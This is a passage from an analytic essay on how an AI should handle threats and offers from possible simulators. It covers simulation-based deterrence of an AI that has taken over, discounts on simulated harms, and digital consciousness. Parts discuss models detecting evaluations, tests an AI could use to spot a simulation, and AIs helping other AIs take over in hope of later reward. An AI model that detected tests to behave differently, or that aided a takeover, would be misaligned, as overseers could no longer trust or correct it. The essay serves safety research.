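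Models do seem to have some of the information they need. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from those in real use. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for each model picked out the test more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between tests and real use, but not that the models act on the difference.

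Telling a model that its situation is real may not convince it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* found that standing instructions saying that users were real did little to persuade models, and that the style of the prompts could outweigh those instructions. An AI that simply believed such statements would be easy to fool, since someone making a threat could make them too.

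A task's content can also suggest that it is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real use, so a model given one could reasonably suspect an evaluation. A location threat would be an extreme case, because no real ones are on record and an AI that received one would have good reason to think someone had made it up. It could refuse on those grounds at little risk. But if it also concluded that the people around it were invented, it would stop protecting them, and a threatener could cause this just by sending an absurd message.

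## Threats and offers that pay out beyond the simulation

An AI that gives no weight to anything inside a simulation may still care what its simulator does outside it. The simulator can watch how the AI behaves, then reward it by building something in base reality or punish it by destroying something there. The harm discount doesn't affect these rewards and punishments, because it covers only harms to simulated beings.

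Most writing on the subject treats payoffs outside the simulation as a way for humanity to restrain a hostile AI. But a hostile simulator could use the same method against a well-meaning AI, and the AI's calculation would be much the same.

### From Nelson's promise to Matolcsi's planets

In Rolf Nelson's 2007 plan, people try to deter a rogue AI by promising that a friendly AI will later simulate it. The copy will have the same observations as the original until it decides whether to destroy humanity. They will shut the copy down if it attacks, but let it finish the computation it cares about if it relents.

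Nelson's *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a page of blog posts about the idea, gives figures for an AI that wants only to keep receiving a reward signal. If the AI takes over in the real world, it gets a reward of 1 if it disregards people and 0.999 if it leaves them reasonable freedom. In the simulation, the friendly AI cuts off all reward unless the copy leaves people free. If *s* is the chance that the AI is simulated, its expected reward is 1 − *s* for disregarding people and 0.999 for leaving them free. Leaving them free is better if *s* is above 0.001.

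Such a small chance is enough because this AI loses almost nothing by sparing people. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, would lose a planet's worth of paperclips, and it might not accept simulated ones as compensation.

Nelson thought the plan would probably fail, and listed features that would make an AI "deterrence-proof". A designer could use these features to protect an AI from simulators. One is an axiom that the AI's world is not a simulation, which would work like a realism weight of zero. Another is a goal that refers only to things "outside any simulation". This could defeat a reward that exists only inside the simulation, but it would make the AI more responsive to outer-world payoffs, because they are exactly what it wants. A third is a rule against being manipulated by rewards or punishments, even when giving in would serve the AI's other goals. This would block outer-world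 payoffs, but it might also stop the AI from making ordinary trades.

*Message to Any Future AI* takes up Nelson's idea and addresses the AI directly. It argues that the AI is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence to humans, and that this simulation may be nested inside any number of others. An AI that believed this couldn't be sure that a reward delivered "outside" its simulation would be in base reality either.

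David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes offering the paperclip maximizer planets in the real universe. Matolcsi imagines a future civilization that has aligned its AI and controls a large part of the universe. It runs many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI, and watches what an unaligned AI does after taking over. To earn the reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If the AI harms people instead, the simulators stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

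The AI must make this commitment before it is clever enough to work out whether its world is simulated, and it is disqualified if it tries to find out first. A real AI will probably eventually realize that it is real, but by then it can no longer go back on the commitment. This rule would also disqualify an AI that investigated how realistic its world was to set a realism weight.

### What the offer is worth to the AI

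In an example of Matolcsi's, half of all civilizations succeed in aligning their AI, and each of these runs two simulations in which an unaligned AI takes over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that has just taken over has a 2/3 chance of being simulated. If it is real, sparing humanity costs it one planet. If it is simulated, it gains ten. The expected gain, in planets, is

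> (2/3) × 10 − (1/3) × 1 = 19/3

or a little over six planets. The harm discount doesn't appear in this calculation. The ten planets are real, and so is the one the AI gives up if it is in base reality. Even with δ at zero, the offer is still worth 19/3 planets.

A realism weight does make a difference, because it multiplies the value of the whole case in which the AI is simulated. The AI then accepts only if

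> *r* × (2/3) × 10 > (1/3) × 1

which means *r* has to be above 1/20. A designer who wanted the AI to refuse would have to set *r* below that.

More generally, if there are *n* simulated AIs for each real one, the reward is *G* planets, and accepting means giving up *c* planets, the AI accepts when *r* is above *c*/(*nG*). With a thousand simulations instead of two, *r* would have to be below one in 10,000 for the AI to refuse. If all the simulated copies shared a fixed combined weight of 0.001, running more of them would make no difference, but a reward of more than 1,000 planets would still persuade the AI, and a civilization that controlled a galaxy could easily provide that.

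An AI may give up much more than one planet by leaving people alive on Earth, because doing so could delay its expansion into space. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay makes about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently unreachable. Matolcsi replies that the simulators could find out how much an AI expected to lose and give it considerably more. If they always gave ten times the expected loss and ran two simulations for each real takeover, the threshold would stay at 1/20.

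As with location threats, the realism weight has to depend on how simulated the AI's own surroundings are, not on how realistic the whole universe is. To weaken this offer, the weight also has to apply to everything the AI can achieve from those surroundings, including payoffs outside the simulation.

This is a strange way to value planets. An AI with an *r* of 0.01 would turn down the ten planets even though it thought it would probably get them and would value them fully once it did. The designer may be glad that a paperclip maximizer is hard to bribe, but no designer sets out to build one, and an AI with good values would turn down ten planets it could have filled with flourishing people.

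### The same payoffs as a threat

Matolcsi presents his plan as an offer, and he opposes threatening AIs with torture. The following threat is constructed for comparison and does not come from his post:

> "Two out of three AIs in your position are in my simulations. Outside the simulations, I control ten inhabited planets. If you are in one of my simulations and you don't hand over Earth, I will destroy those planets."

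If the AI is real, handing over Earth puts it in the hands of the threatener's allies. Suppose this is as bad as losing one inhabited planet, and that the AI gives no weight to what happens to people inside simulations. Its expected results, in planets, are:

| | Gives up Earth | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Matolcsi's offer | +19/3 | 0 |
| The constructed threat | −1/3 | −20/3 |

In both rows, giving up Earth is better by 19/3 planets, so the harm discount doesn't help, and the AI keeps Earth only if its realism weight is below 1/20. But the offer leaves the AI better off than if nobody had made it, while the threat leaves it worse off whatever it does. A realism weight low enough to protect the AI from this threat would also make it reject the offer.

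The harm discount can even make the threat more effective. Suppose the threatener controls only one inhabited planet outside the simulation, so the expected loss from refusing is 2/3 of a planet. An AI that cared fully about the people around it would refuse, because handing over Earth would mean losing a whole planet whether or not those people were simulated. An AI that ignored simulated people would count that loss only if the people were real. Its expected loss from handing over Earth would be 1/3 of a planet, so it would comply. This is another reason for a designer to exempt the AI's own surroundings from the harm discount.

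An outer-world threat is also harder to make, because the threatener can't create the victims by copying a file. It must be able to destroy real planets, or something else the AI values. But it may not need ten planets for every simulation. Identical copies of the AI all make the same choice, so the threatener could threaten all of them with the loss of the same ten planets.

The two discounts protect against different things:

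| What the simulator threatens or promises | Harm discount | Realism weight |
|---|---|---|
| To torture simulated people, when the AI knows it is outside | Protects if low enough | No effect |
| To torture the AI itself if it is a simulated copy | Little effect | Protects if low enough |
| To reward or punish a simulated AI in base reality | No effect, or makes things worse | Protects if low enough and if it covers payoffs outside |

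### Who would pay, and for what

Nate Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) criticized several earlier plans of this kind. In one, humanity persuades a paperclip maximizer to hand over half the reachable universe, then uses some of that half to simulate the maximizer and reward it. If the reward is 1 percent of the universe, the maximizer gets 51 percent by cooperating and 100 percent by taking everything. This objection is decisive against that plan, but Matolcsi's plan avoids it because the reward comes from civilizations that aligned their AI without the maximizer's help, and they ask for only one planet in return.

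Soares also sees no reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans. They might instead reward an AI for achieving its own goals well, or for making corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of a civilization like ours would have at least as much reason as anyone to simulate Earth at this moment. He wrote the post partly as evidence for a future AI that some humans really would reward it for sparing Earth. Several commenters doubted that survivors would still want to give up planets for people who hadn't survived. Matolcsi expected to feel less strongly about it by then, so he wanted to commit in advance. Someone else replied that a young AI wouldn't know whether people would keep such a commitment, and would put the chance at one half. Sparing Earth would then still be worth three planets in the example.

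A threatener has less difficulty here, because it can tell the AI exactly what it wants. But anyone can send such a message, so the AI would have to decide whether the sender was likely to be running simulations.

Another commenter pointed out that an AI that had taken over could also run simulations, and reward copies of its younger self for taking over without sparing anyone. If alignment is hard, an AI is more likely to win than humanity, so it might be able to run far more simulations. Matolcsi replied that the reward would take more resources than the computing. Some people would give up much more than one planet to save Earth, while an AI that values every planet equally would not give up more than one planet to keep one.

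### Whether the number of copies matters

Commenting on Matolcsi's post, Soares makes the more basic objection that an AI that cares about the outside world has no reason to care how many of its instances are simulated, only how many planets it gets in total. In the example, an AI with a policy of sparing humanity gives up one planet in the civilization that failed and gains twenty in the one that succeeded, for a net gain of nineteen. A single simulation that yielded twenty planets would have the same result.

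This doesn't make the offer less attractive, because the gain of nineteen planets, divided among the three AIs, is still 19/3. But it means simulators can't fool such an AI by running a million copies and paying each of them almost nothing. Matolcsi agrees that for an AI that maximizes expected utility, paying ten planets in each of a million simulations is no better than paying ten million planets in one. He would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over might not reason this way, and because the simulators might need them to predict what the AI would do.

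An AI that compares whole policies doesn't need to work out where it is, so a realism weight based on location would seem not to apply. A designer could still apply *r* to what the AI's simulated instances achieve. The policy would then be worth 20*r* − 1 planets, and the threshold for *r* would again be 1/20.

Other AIs might care about the experiences of their instances instead of the outside world. Soares thinks such AIs would see the plan as a threat and ignore it. Without the plan, there might be one instance, whose reward signal stays at the maximum for as long as possible. The plan adds many instances that do worse, at least if they don't cooperate, so the AI may prefer that nobody had thought of the plan. The simulators also have no reason to go ahead if they know the AI will refuse.

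Whether this is right depends on the terms. Matolcsi wants every AI he creates to be better off for having existed, partly so that his proposal won't count as a threat. That is plausible for the offer of ten planets, since an AI that refuses it may still get a server. His terms for an AI that only wants to survive are harsher. It is certain to survive if it hands power to a successor aligned with humanity, has a 50 percent chance if it merely spares people, and has at most a 25 percent chance if it harms them unnecessarily. A 25 percent chance of survival is better than never existing, but worse than being left alone, since it means a 75 percent chance of being switched off. Soares's objection is much stronger against these terms than against the offer of planets.

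### How rare the successful civilizations are

The plan also needs enough successful civilizations to provide resources on behalf of the unsuccessful ones. Soares discusses this in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps splitting into branches. The estimated chance that humanity will succeed can differ from the share of branches in which it does. For example, someone might put the chance at 20 percent because they don't know how hard alignment is, even if nearly all the branches from the present end the same way.

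If success required 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 40 billion trillion, would succeed. By Soares's rough estimate, the survivors could trade away everything they had and still not secure a single star for the other branches.

Matolcsi replied that the payers could come from any civilization similar enough to make the same kind of promise, including branches that split off 200 years ago rather than today. He also argued that if success were so improbable from here, one person's work on AI safety could hardly change the odds, and Soares would do more good by buying mosquito nets. Soares accepted that 75 coin tosses would very likely be enough for success if they started 50 years ago, because they could change which people were born. But he thinks more distantly related civilizations would have many more lost civilizations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

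### Finding the right AI to simulate

Soares's most technical objection was that simulators wouldn't know which AI to simulate. They can imagine a huge number of plausible AIs, but only a few ever take over a real civilization. If the simulators' guesses contain N more bits of uncertainty than reality does, only about one in 2ᴺ of their simulations will match a real AI. A real AI could then be almost certain that it was not in a simulation.

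Suppose there are 1,024 equally plausible AI designs, which is ten bits of uncertainty, and real civilizations that fail always produce design 317. The simulators don't know this, so they pick two designs at random. The chance that either is 317 is only about 1 in 500.

Matolcsi answered that the AI doesn't know which design is real either. Before it looks at its own design, it has a 2/3 chance of being simulated. It then finds that it is design 317. As far as it knows, this had a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening whether it is real or simulated, so the discovery doesn't change the 2/3 chance. It should still accept the offer, even though the simulators have probably never run a design like its own.

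The objection would work if the AI knew more than the simulators. If the AI could work out that every real AI has design 317, the odds that it was simulated would fall from 2:1 to 2:1,024. It would then lose almost a full planet on average by sparing humanity. But a young AI is unlikely to understand the distribution of real AIs better than a civilization that has had millions of years to study it.

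Matolcsi proposed a bet that a panel of judges would settle. While he and Soares were working out the terms, Soares conceded that the argument was "straightforwardly incorrect". He accepted that simulators might not need to guess, because they could wait until life that had evolved nearby was about to launch an unaligned AI, and use that as their sample. More importantly, if AIs can't tell which case they are in, they control more of the universe on average by accepting such offers than by refusing them.

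The concession doesn't cover simulations that an AI can detect. Another commenter argued that an ideal reasoner could tell a perfect simulation from a very good one, and Soares agreed that it may be hard in practice to fool a superintelligence. In his 2022 post, he suggests some tests the AI could use. It could make very clever stock trades and see whether the market reacted as it would with real people, or solve problems that need more computing power than a simulation is likely to have. Matolcsi expects that the simulators could defeat such tests, if necessary by interfering with the AI's sensors or even its thinking.

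Soares and Matolcsi also still disagree about whether the simulations are needed. Soares thinks the plan amounts to selling humanity to nearby aliens. The aliens could introduce themselves to an AI and buy its creators openly, instead of hiding from it and paying it two stars if it gives up one. He thinks the result would be the same, but people would be less likely to assume that the buyers were friendly. Matolcsi would run simulations anyway, because they would give an AI some reason to spare people even if it found no aliens in the part of the universe it could reach.

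### Payoffs from the future

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, considers distant rewards that don't require the AI to be in a simulation. It speculates that some AIs motivated by things like reward or continued deployment might help other AIs take over because they expect the winners to reward them afterward. It also mentions a related idea of Carlsmith's, in which an AI that cares only about the near future believes it is in a simulation.

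Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from May 2026, adds that such AIs often take few resources to satisfy, so other AIs or people who want power could easily influence them. They might respond to "remote incentives" from someone who never gained access to the project that built them.

If the reward comes from a future AI in the same world, neither discount applies. The offer can work even if the AI is certain that it is in base reality and nobody runs a simulation. The AI only has to expect that someone will later know what it did and have the power to reward it. To defend against such offers, a designer would have to make the AI less interested in rewards from any outsider.

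## The moral cost if simulated minds can suffer

Discounting simulated harms heavily enough stops an AI from surrendering to General Thud's aliens, whether or not the copies in the spheres can feel anything. Refusing does the copies no harm if they feel nothing, but if they can suffer, the AI is ignoring the torture of a trillion people. How much harm the discount allows therefore depends largely on whether software can suffer, and philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about this.

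### The case for counting simulated people

Bostrom and Shulman accept the substrate-independence thesis, that "mental states can supervene on any of a broad class of physical substrates". On this view, a system can have experiences if it carries out the right computations, whether in neurons or silicon chips, so a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They also propose that two beings with the same functions and the same experiences have the same moral status, even if they are made of different materials or came into existence in different ways. A copy that a threatener makes for torture would then matter as much as the person it came from.

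They allow a possible exception for relationships. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren holds that ties to others give babies and pets a higher moral status than their mental capacities alone would. A defender of the discount might say that simulated strangers have no such ties to the AI, but on Warren's view the right mental capacities are enough for moral status on their own, and relationships raise a being's status rather than lower it.

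In *Reality+*, Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that studies how people react to torture by torturing simulated humans with fully working simulated brains. He thinks this would be horrific if the simulated humans were conscious, because consciousness is what gives a being moral status. When he polled people about a runaway trolley, most said they would rather let it kill five "zombies", which resemble humans but experience nothing, than one conscious human. He also argues that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same kind of consciousness as the original. It would therefore be wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. An AI that gave harms inside simulations one-millionth the weight of harms outside (δ = 0.000001) would let 999,999 simulated people die to save one person outside.

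Chalmers gives a good argument against the view that people in base reality matter more simply because they are there. He asks us to suppose that we are the simulated ones, and that our simulators could save one of their own by killing five of us. Few of us would accept that they were entitled to do it. The argument doesn't rule out a discount that designers choose for strategic reasons, since they could agree that simulated people matter equally and still want the AI to act as if they didn't.

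### Whether consciousness needs biology

Chalmers's best-known argument that silicon could be conscious is a thought experiment in which engineers replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that do exactly the same job. The person behaves the same throughout. If consciousness needed biology, it would fade or vanish at some point while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed, which is hard to believe.

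In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that nobody could make perfect silicon replacements for neurons. Some neurons apparently fire to clear waste products from their own metabolism, so their replacements would need a silicon metabolism too. Seth also points out that an algorithm stays the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart, while a living thing has to resist decay continuously. He thinks consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation.

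The finding about waste shows that replacing neurons is harder than the thought experiment suggests, but it doesn't show that clearing waste has anything to do with consciousness. A detailed simulation could also include the metabolism and its effects on firing. Seth could answer that a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive.

Godfrey-Smith (2025) also objects to the idea of a perfect simulation. Chalmers argues that simulated people could have human experiences by supposing that a computer perfectly simulates every neuron and all the brain's electrochemical activity. Chalmers replied that a simulation only has to be humanlike. Brains are noisy, so they can't depend on infinite precision, and he asked how much it could matter if a neuron fired a femtosecond late. Godfrey-Smith answered that his target was the argument about experience, which uses the perfect case as a premise. The point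 about noise makes it plausible that an imperfect simulation would behave like a person, but Chalmers still needs a reason to think that the details it leaves out don't affect what it feels.

Consciousness may instead require biological machinery, a possibility the philosopher Ned Block raises in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026). According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block distinguishes this machinery from the computational roles it plays, and argues that many theories overlook the possibility that the machinery is necessary. *Artificial Persons* (2026) reports that he considers it undetermined whether the roles, the machinery or both matter, and that he thinks nobody can adequately assess AI consciousness until this is settled.

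### Whether a simulation only describes suffering

A simulated brain may feel nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Lerchner (2026) gives a recent version of this argument in *The Abstraction Fallacy*. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, and Lerchner argues that they count as symbols only because a conscious "mapmaker" has decided which voltages mean what. On this view, computation depends on a mind that already exists, and Lerchner concludes that computation can't produce a new one.

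Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, agree that an observer's labels can't make anything conscious. A climate model represents a storm only because someone reads its numbers as pressure and temperature. But a computer running a brain simulation also has its own causal organization, which anyone could test by disturbing one part and seeing how the rest responds. If consciousness depends on causal organization and the computer has the right kind, calling the result a simulation doesn't make it any less conscious. Kanai and Ma don't think every simulation would qualify, because a giant lookup table could give the same answers as a person without any of the same internal processes. They conclude that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to say what it lacks.

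*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that a simulated calculator really does calculate. The water analogy works only if pain is more like wetness than like arithmetic, and the two sides disagree about which it is.

Integrated information theory offers one account of what a simulation would lack, because it ties consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of the hardware. Kanai and Ma cite Findlay and colleagues, who argue that, on this theory, an ordinary computer could reproduce everything a system does without sharing its experience.

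Neither this theory nor Lerchner's argument supports giving people less weight because they are simulated. Lerchner allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) notes that this makes machine consciousness an open question about implementation. A threatener might therefore need special hardware to make its victims suffer. An AI that took these views seriously would ask what hardware the victims were running on. A harm discount under the computer rule would apply to all hardware, including any on which the suffering was real.

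### Whether running a simulation adds any suffering

A more radical view is that every possible world already exists, including every world in which someone suffers. On this view, a program that simulates a tortured man would reveal his suffering rather than create it, so running it a trillion times would hurt him no more than running it once.

If this were right, an AI could ignore threats against simulated hostages without discounting their suffering. But there is little evidence that every possible world exists. The same reasoning would also imply that torturing a physical prisoner adds no suffering, because a world in which that happens is possible too.

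In *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre raises a more modest doubt through a story. A djinn simulates an enemy's brain to make him suffer. At first it computes his quantum state one moment after another. Then it finds an equivalent method that can jump to any moment, so it could compute his state every nanosecond or only once a minute. The djinn can no longer work out when the suffering happens, or whether just choosing the equations would be enough to cause it.

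Kanai and Ma's approach suggests a partial answer. Machines with different causal organizations can perform mathematically equivalent calculations, so the djinn's shortcut might produce the right numbers without any pain. If so, a threatener could use a shortcut to produce a convincing record of torture with no victim, and an AI that saw only the record would have trouble telling whether anyone had suffered.

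### How much doubt remains

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort 14 objections to digital consciousness by how much each would rule out. Some deny that computation is enough for consciousness but leave open that a digital system could be conscious. Others would make digital consciousness unlikely, and only the strongest would make it impossible. Campero and colleagues disagree about which objections succeed. They recommend dividing one's credence, or degree of belief, among the objections, and say that digital consciousness still merits attention if any credence is left over.

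*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise. The median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that computer systems could in principle have subjective experience, and respondents thought brain simulations were the type most likely to have it. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 70 percent of whom expected AI consciousness by 2100. It also lists Seth, Godfrey-Smith and Block among prominent theorists who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all.

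These surveys measure opinion about a question nobody yet knows how to test, but they make it hard to justify being nearly certain that simulated people feel nothing.

### What the discount does to a 10 percent credence

Suppose an AI gives only a 10 percent credence to the claim that simulated beings can suffer, and a threatener is about to torture a trillion of them. The expected number of victims is

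> 0.1 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 100,000,000,000

or a hundred billion. In fact, either all of them will suffer or none will, but an AI that maximizes expected utility treats the risk as equivalent to a hundred billion certain victims. With δ at one in a million, it treats the risk as equivalent to only a hundred thousand. It would let the torture go ahead if the only way to prevent it was to inflict the same suffering on 100,001 people outside the simulation.

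| Credence that simulated beings can suffer | Expected victims out of a trillion | Victims as the AI counts them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 10 percent | 100 billion | 100,000 |
| 90 percent | 900 billion | 900,000 |
| 100 percent | 1 trillion | 1 million |

In these calculations, the discount has the same effect as a much lower credence that simulated beings can suffer. Multiplying a 10 percent credence by a one-in-a-million discount gives one in ten million, so the AI acts as if it had no discount but was 99.99999 percent sure that they can't suffer. None of the arguments against digital consciousness justifies that much confidence. Chalmers considers a similar risk in *Sentience and Moral Status*, where he is inclined to think that zombies don't matter, but says that even a one-in-a-thousand chance that they matter as much as conscious chickens would make it reasonable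 to save a thousand zombies instead of one chicken.

Better evidence would do little to correct the AI. If neuroscientists proved that simulated people suffer, its credence would rise from 10 percent to 100 percent, and it would give their suffering ten times as much weight. But the discount would still divide that weight by a million, so the AI would count the trillion victims as a million.

The hundred billion comes from multiplying a huge number by a 10 percent probability, which is not small enough to make the result suspect. The AI paid Pascal's mugger because it multiplied a huge number by a far smaller probability. People reasonably insure their homes against disasters with much less than a 10 percent chance of happening.

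### Refused threats, neglect and abuse

In the example, the victims suffer because the AI refuses a demand and the threatener carries out its threat. The discount is responsible for only some cases like this. A threatener may torture its victims whatever the AI does, and even an AI that cared fully about them would refuse a large enough demand. The discount adds the cases in which a fully caring AI would have given in, many of which involve small demands. With δ at one in a million, an AI won't give up two lives to save a million simulated people from death. Refusing may still be defensible, because giving in encourages more threats, and most people would mainly blame the torturer.

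These excuses don't apply when the AI neglects simulated people whom nobody is using against it. Suppose the cooling system fails at a data center where 900,000 uploads live. They will all die unless the AI diverts power from a hospital, where one patient would die as a result. The AI counts the uploads together as nine-tenths of a person, so it leaves the power where it is, even though saving them wouldn't give anyone a reason to make threats.

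Simulated people in ordinary danger could easily outnumber hostages. In a Sentience Institute study of simulations and catastrophic risks, Bradford Saad estimates a chance of about 60 percent that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible if technological progress continues over the next century. If they become feasible, he puts the chance that nobody will run them on a large scale at 25 percent. Together, these figures give about a 45 percent chance that someone will. By his definitions, someone would then be running at least thousands of simulations, each with at least tens of thousands of minds.

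Saad describes several ways these minds might suffer without anyone making a threat. Researchers might simulate wars and disasters to learn from them. Players might send conscious characters into battle, perhaps without realizing the characters were conscious. Companies might keep virtual workers anxiously focused because it made them more productive.

Saad also suggests that manipulative agents might run simulations full of suffering to make their threats credible, or move uncooperative and unproductive digital minds into unpleasant simulations so that others would behave. In the second scenario, the threatened minds are themselves digital, so the threatener doesn't need separate hostages. Saad considers such scenarios at least somewhat plausible but gives no probability for threats in particular. His study gives a reason to take simulation-based threats seriously, but it also suggests that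 they would be only one of several sources of simulated suffering. Discounting all simulated harms would make the AI nearly indifferent to suffering from any of these sources.

People may also treat simulated minds worse once they learn that the AI discounts harms inside simulations. As Saad points out, someone who enjoys causing suffering today has a reason to hide it from people who would intervene. If everyone knew that the most powerful AI would not intervene, sadists would have less reason to hide what they do. The designer can't solve this by keeping the discount secret, because a secret discount doesn't deter threateners.

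Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could police such abuse by searching a private computer for mistreated minds, reporting any crime it found, and then discarding its memory of everything it had seen. An AI with a low δ could do this work if ordered to, but it would have little reason of its own to do it well.

### Uploads, future people and the AI's own simulations

If the discount applies to minds because they are software, or because of who runs the servers, it also applies to uploads. Bostrom and Shulman think emulation could count as survival for the person emulated, much like waking from a coma. If so, the AI may be discounting the pain of someone whose pain it counted in full before they were uploaded.

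If many people eventually live as software, the discount could affect most of the future. Saad thinks that much of the future's expected positive value lies in large virtual paradises, and that even a civilization confined to our solar system might run trillions of happy minds. An AI that discounted only simulated harms could still help build such a paradise, though it would give little weight to any suffering there. But designers may have to discount simulated happiness too, so that nobody can create blissful simulated people and threaten to switch them off. The AI would then assign almost no value to a virtual paradise, and would give the resources to a much smaller number of biological people.

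An AI could also harm minds in its own simulations. Saad warns that designers could copy the values of an otherwise virtuous person who happened not to care about suffering inside an AI's own subroutines. The AI might then behave well toward everyone outside while harming vast numbers of minds that it simulates for planning. The operator rule is meant to prevent this by giving full weight to any mind the AI itself runs.

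It isn't always obvious who is running a mind, though. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulated human mind that belongs to a company called OpenMind. Emma divides hard problems among copies of herself that exist just long enough to solve their part. She assigns the work, but OpenMind owns the computers. If the company counts as the operator, an AI in Emma's position could discount the suffering of its own helpers. To avoid this, the designer would have to count the AI as the operator of any mind it causes to run, even on someone else's machine.

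### Whether indifference could prevent suffering

A defender of the discount can reply that caring about simulated people puts them in danger, because threateners create victims when someone will give in to save them. If nobody would give in, a threatener would have no reason to create them, and the discount might reduce the total amount of suffering.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a caring AI receives 100 threats, each against a million simulated people. It gives in to 90 and refuses 10, and the threateners carry out the threats it refuses, so 10 million people suffer. An AI with a very low δ receives only five threats, all from people who doubt its indifference. It refuses them all, and 5 million people suffer, 5 million fewer than under the caring AI. But if the caring AI would also have rescued 20 million simulated people from abuse unrelated to threats, the discount leaves 15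 million more people suffering overall.

Let A be the number of people who suffer because of threats if the AI cares, and B the number if it has the discount. Let C be the number of other simulated people whom only a caring AI would rescue, and D the number whom others harm because they know the AI doesn't care. If everyone suffers equally, the discount reduces simulated suffering when

> A − B > C + D

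A can be small. If threateners wait for a refusal before creating their victims, and the caring AI always gives in, nobody is tortured except perhaps in demonstrations. The discount can't prevent much simulated suffering in this case, though giving in may be disastrous in other ways because the demands could be terrible. The discount prevents the most simulated suffering when the alternative is an AI that gives in often enough to attract threats and refuses often enough for threateners to carry many of them out.

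B is small only if threateners believe the discount is real, don't torture people anyway to protect their reputations, and have no other target. Even if one AI is indifferent, a threatener still has a motive to create victims if it can use them against a government or another AI that cares. If threateners switch to physical victims, total suffering may not fall even if simulated suffering does.

C and D are small only if few simulated people exist apart from hostages, or if someone else protects those people. This might be true soon after the first brain emulations, when laboratories run a handful under supervision. It would be much less likely in a world with cities of uploads and millions of virtual workers. The argument is therefore strongest when simulated minds are rare but threateners can already create them in large numbers.

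Bostrom and Shulman suggest a narrower way to remove such a motive. They think a society could justifiably limit the political power of minds copied illegally in large numbers, so that nobody could win elections by copying voters. The copies would keep their full moral status, and nobody would have to ignore their pain.

### Whether the discount would survive reflection

An AI might keep the discount just because its present values favor keeping it. If it considered caring fully about simulated people, it would foresee paying ransoms it now refuses, to save people it now counts as a millionth of a person each. Fred protested at the idea of losing his concern for the copies, and an indifferent AI would have the same kind of reason to resist gaining such concern.

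Designers who don't want to fix an AI's values so firmly could instead build one that tries to act on the values it would hold after careful thought, or on what they would want if they understood more. That AI would examine why it discounts harms inside simulations. It would find that its designers chose the discount because it was useful, and that they may never have believed simulated people mattered less.

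A value can have a self-interested origin and still be right. Concern for other people may have evolved partly because it helped our ancestors cooperate, but few of us would abandon it on learning this, and it also seems right on its own merits. A particular value of δ is harder to defend on its merits. δ has to fall as computing gets cheaper to keep threats unprofitable, and it is hard to think of a plausible moral theory on which a person's worth depends on the price of computing.

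The AI might also notice that it is software itself. If it can suffer, any principle that software's suffering hardly matters would apply to its own suffering too. It could avoid a contradiction by caring only about itself, much as Thud does. But it could hardly expect another AI or a human simulator to accept this as a reason to treat it well.

If the makers adopted the discount to reduce suffering, the AI would have a better reason to keep it, but only while A − B was greater than C + D. Someone would have to keep checking this as the number of simulated people grew. An AI with a low δ would have little reason to check, because it would hardly care about the answer.

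An AI that revises its values in response to good arguments would give threateners another method of attack. A threatener could send Chalmers's argument along with its demand. If the argument persuaded the AI, the threatener would regain its full leverage.

Designers could try to prevent this by making the AI unwilling to think about the subject. In Bradley and Saad's story, OpenMind modifies Emma until her values feel authentic to her, then gives her an aversion to reflecting on them as an extra safeguard. Bradley and Saad argue that treating a human this way would be grossly wrong. Even if the AI had no moral status, such an aversion would make it less likely to notice when the discount caused unintended harm, such as the deaths of the uploads in the data center.

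The AI's makers might also change their minds about the discount, especially if some of them later become uploads. If they keep the power to remove it, a threatener can threaten them instead of the AI, since they may still care about simulated people and could order the AI to give in. If they give up that power, the discount protects better, but they can't correct it if they come to believe that simulated people matter as much as anyone else.

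## Refusing threats while still caring about simulated beings

An AI can refuse to give in to threats against simulated people and still care about them. Its designers could leave its values alone and change how it responds to threats.

Several readers of the Thud story thought that Fred's therapist was treating the wrong problem. Fred's concern for the copies leads to surrender only if he also follows the rule of waiting for a threat and then choosing whichever answer causes less suffering from that point on. One reader asked why anyone would blame concern for distant strangers when the fault could equally lie in the rule. The reader who had compared the debate to crossing roads on prime-numbered minutes called it a false dilemma. This reader thought Thud should surrender if his readiness to do so doesn't affect the chance of receiving an ultimatum, and refuse if aliens are sufficiently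 less likely to threaten a planet that would refuse. The story doesn't say which is true, so readers rely on their experience of human blackmailers, who prefer victims who pay.

### How a refusal policy works

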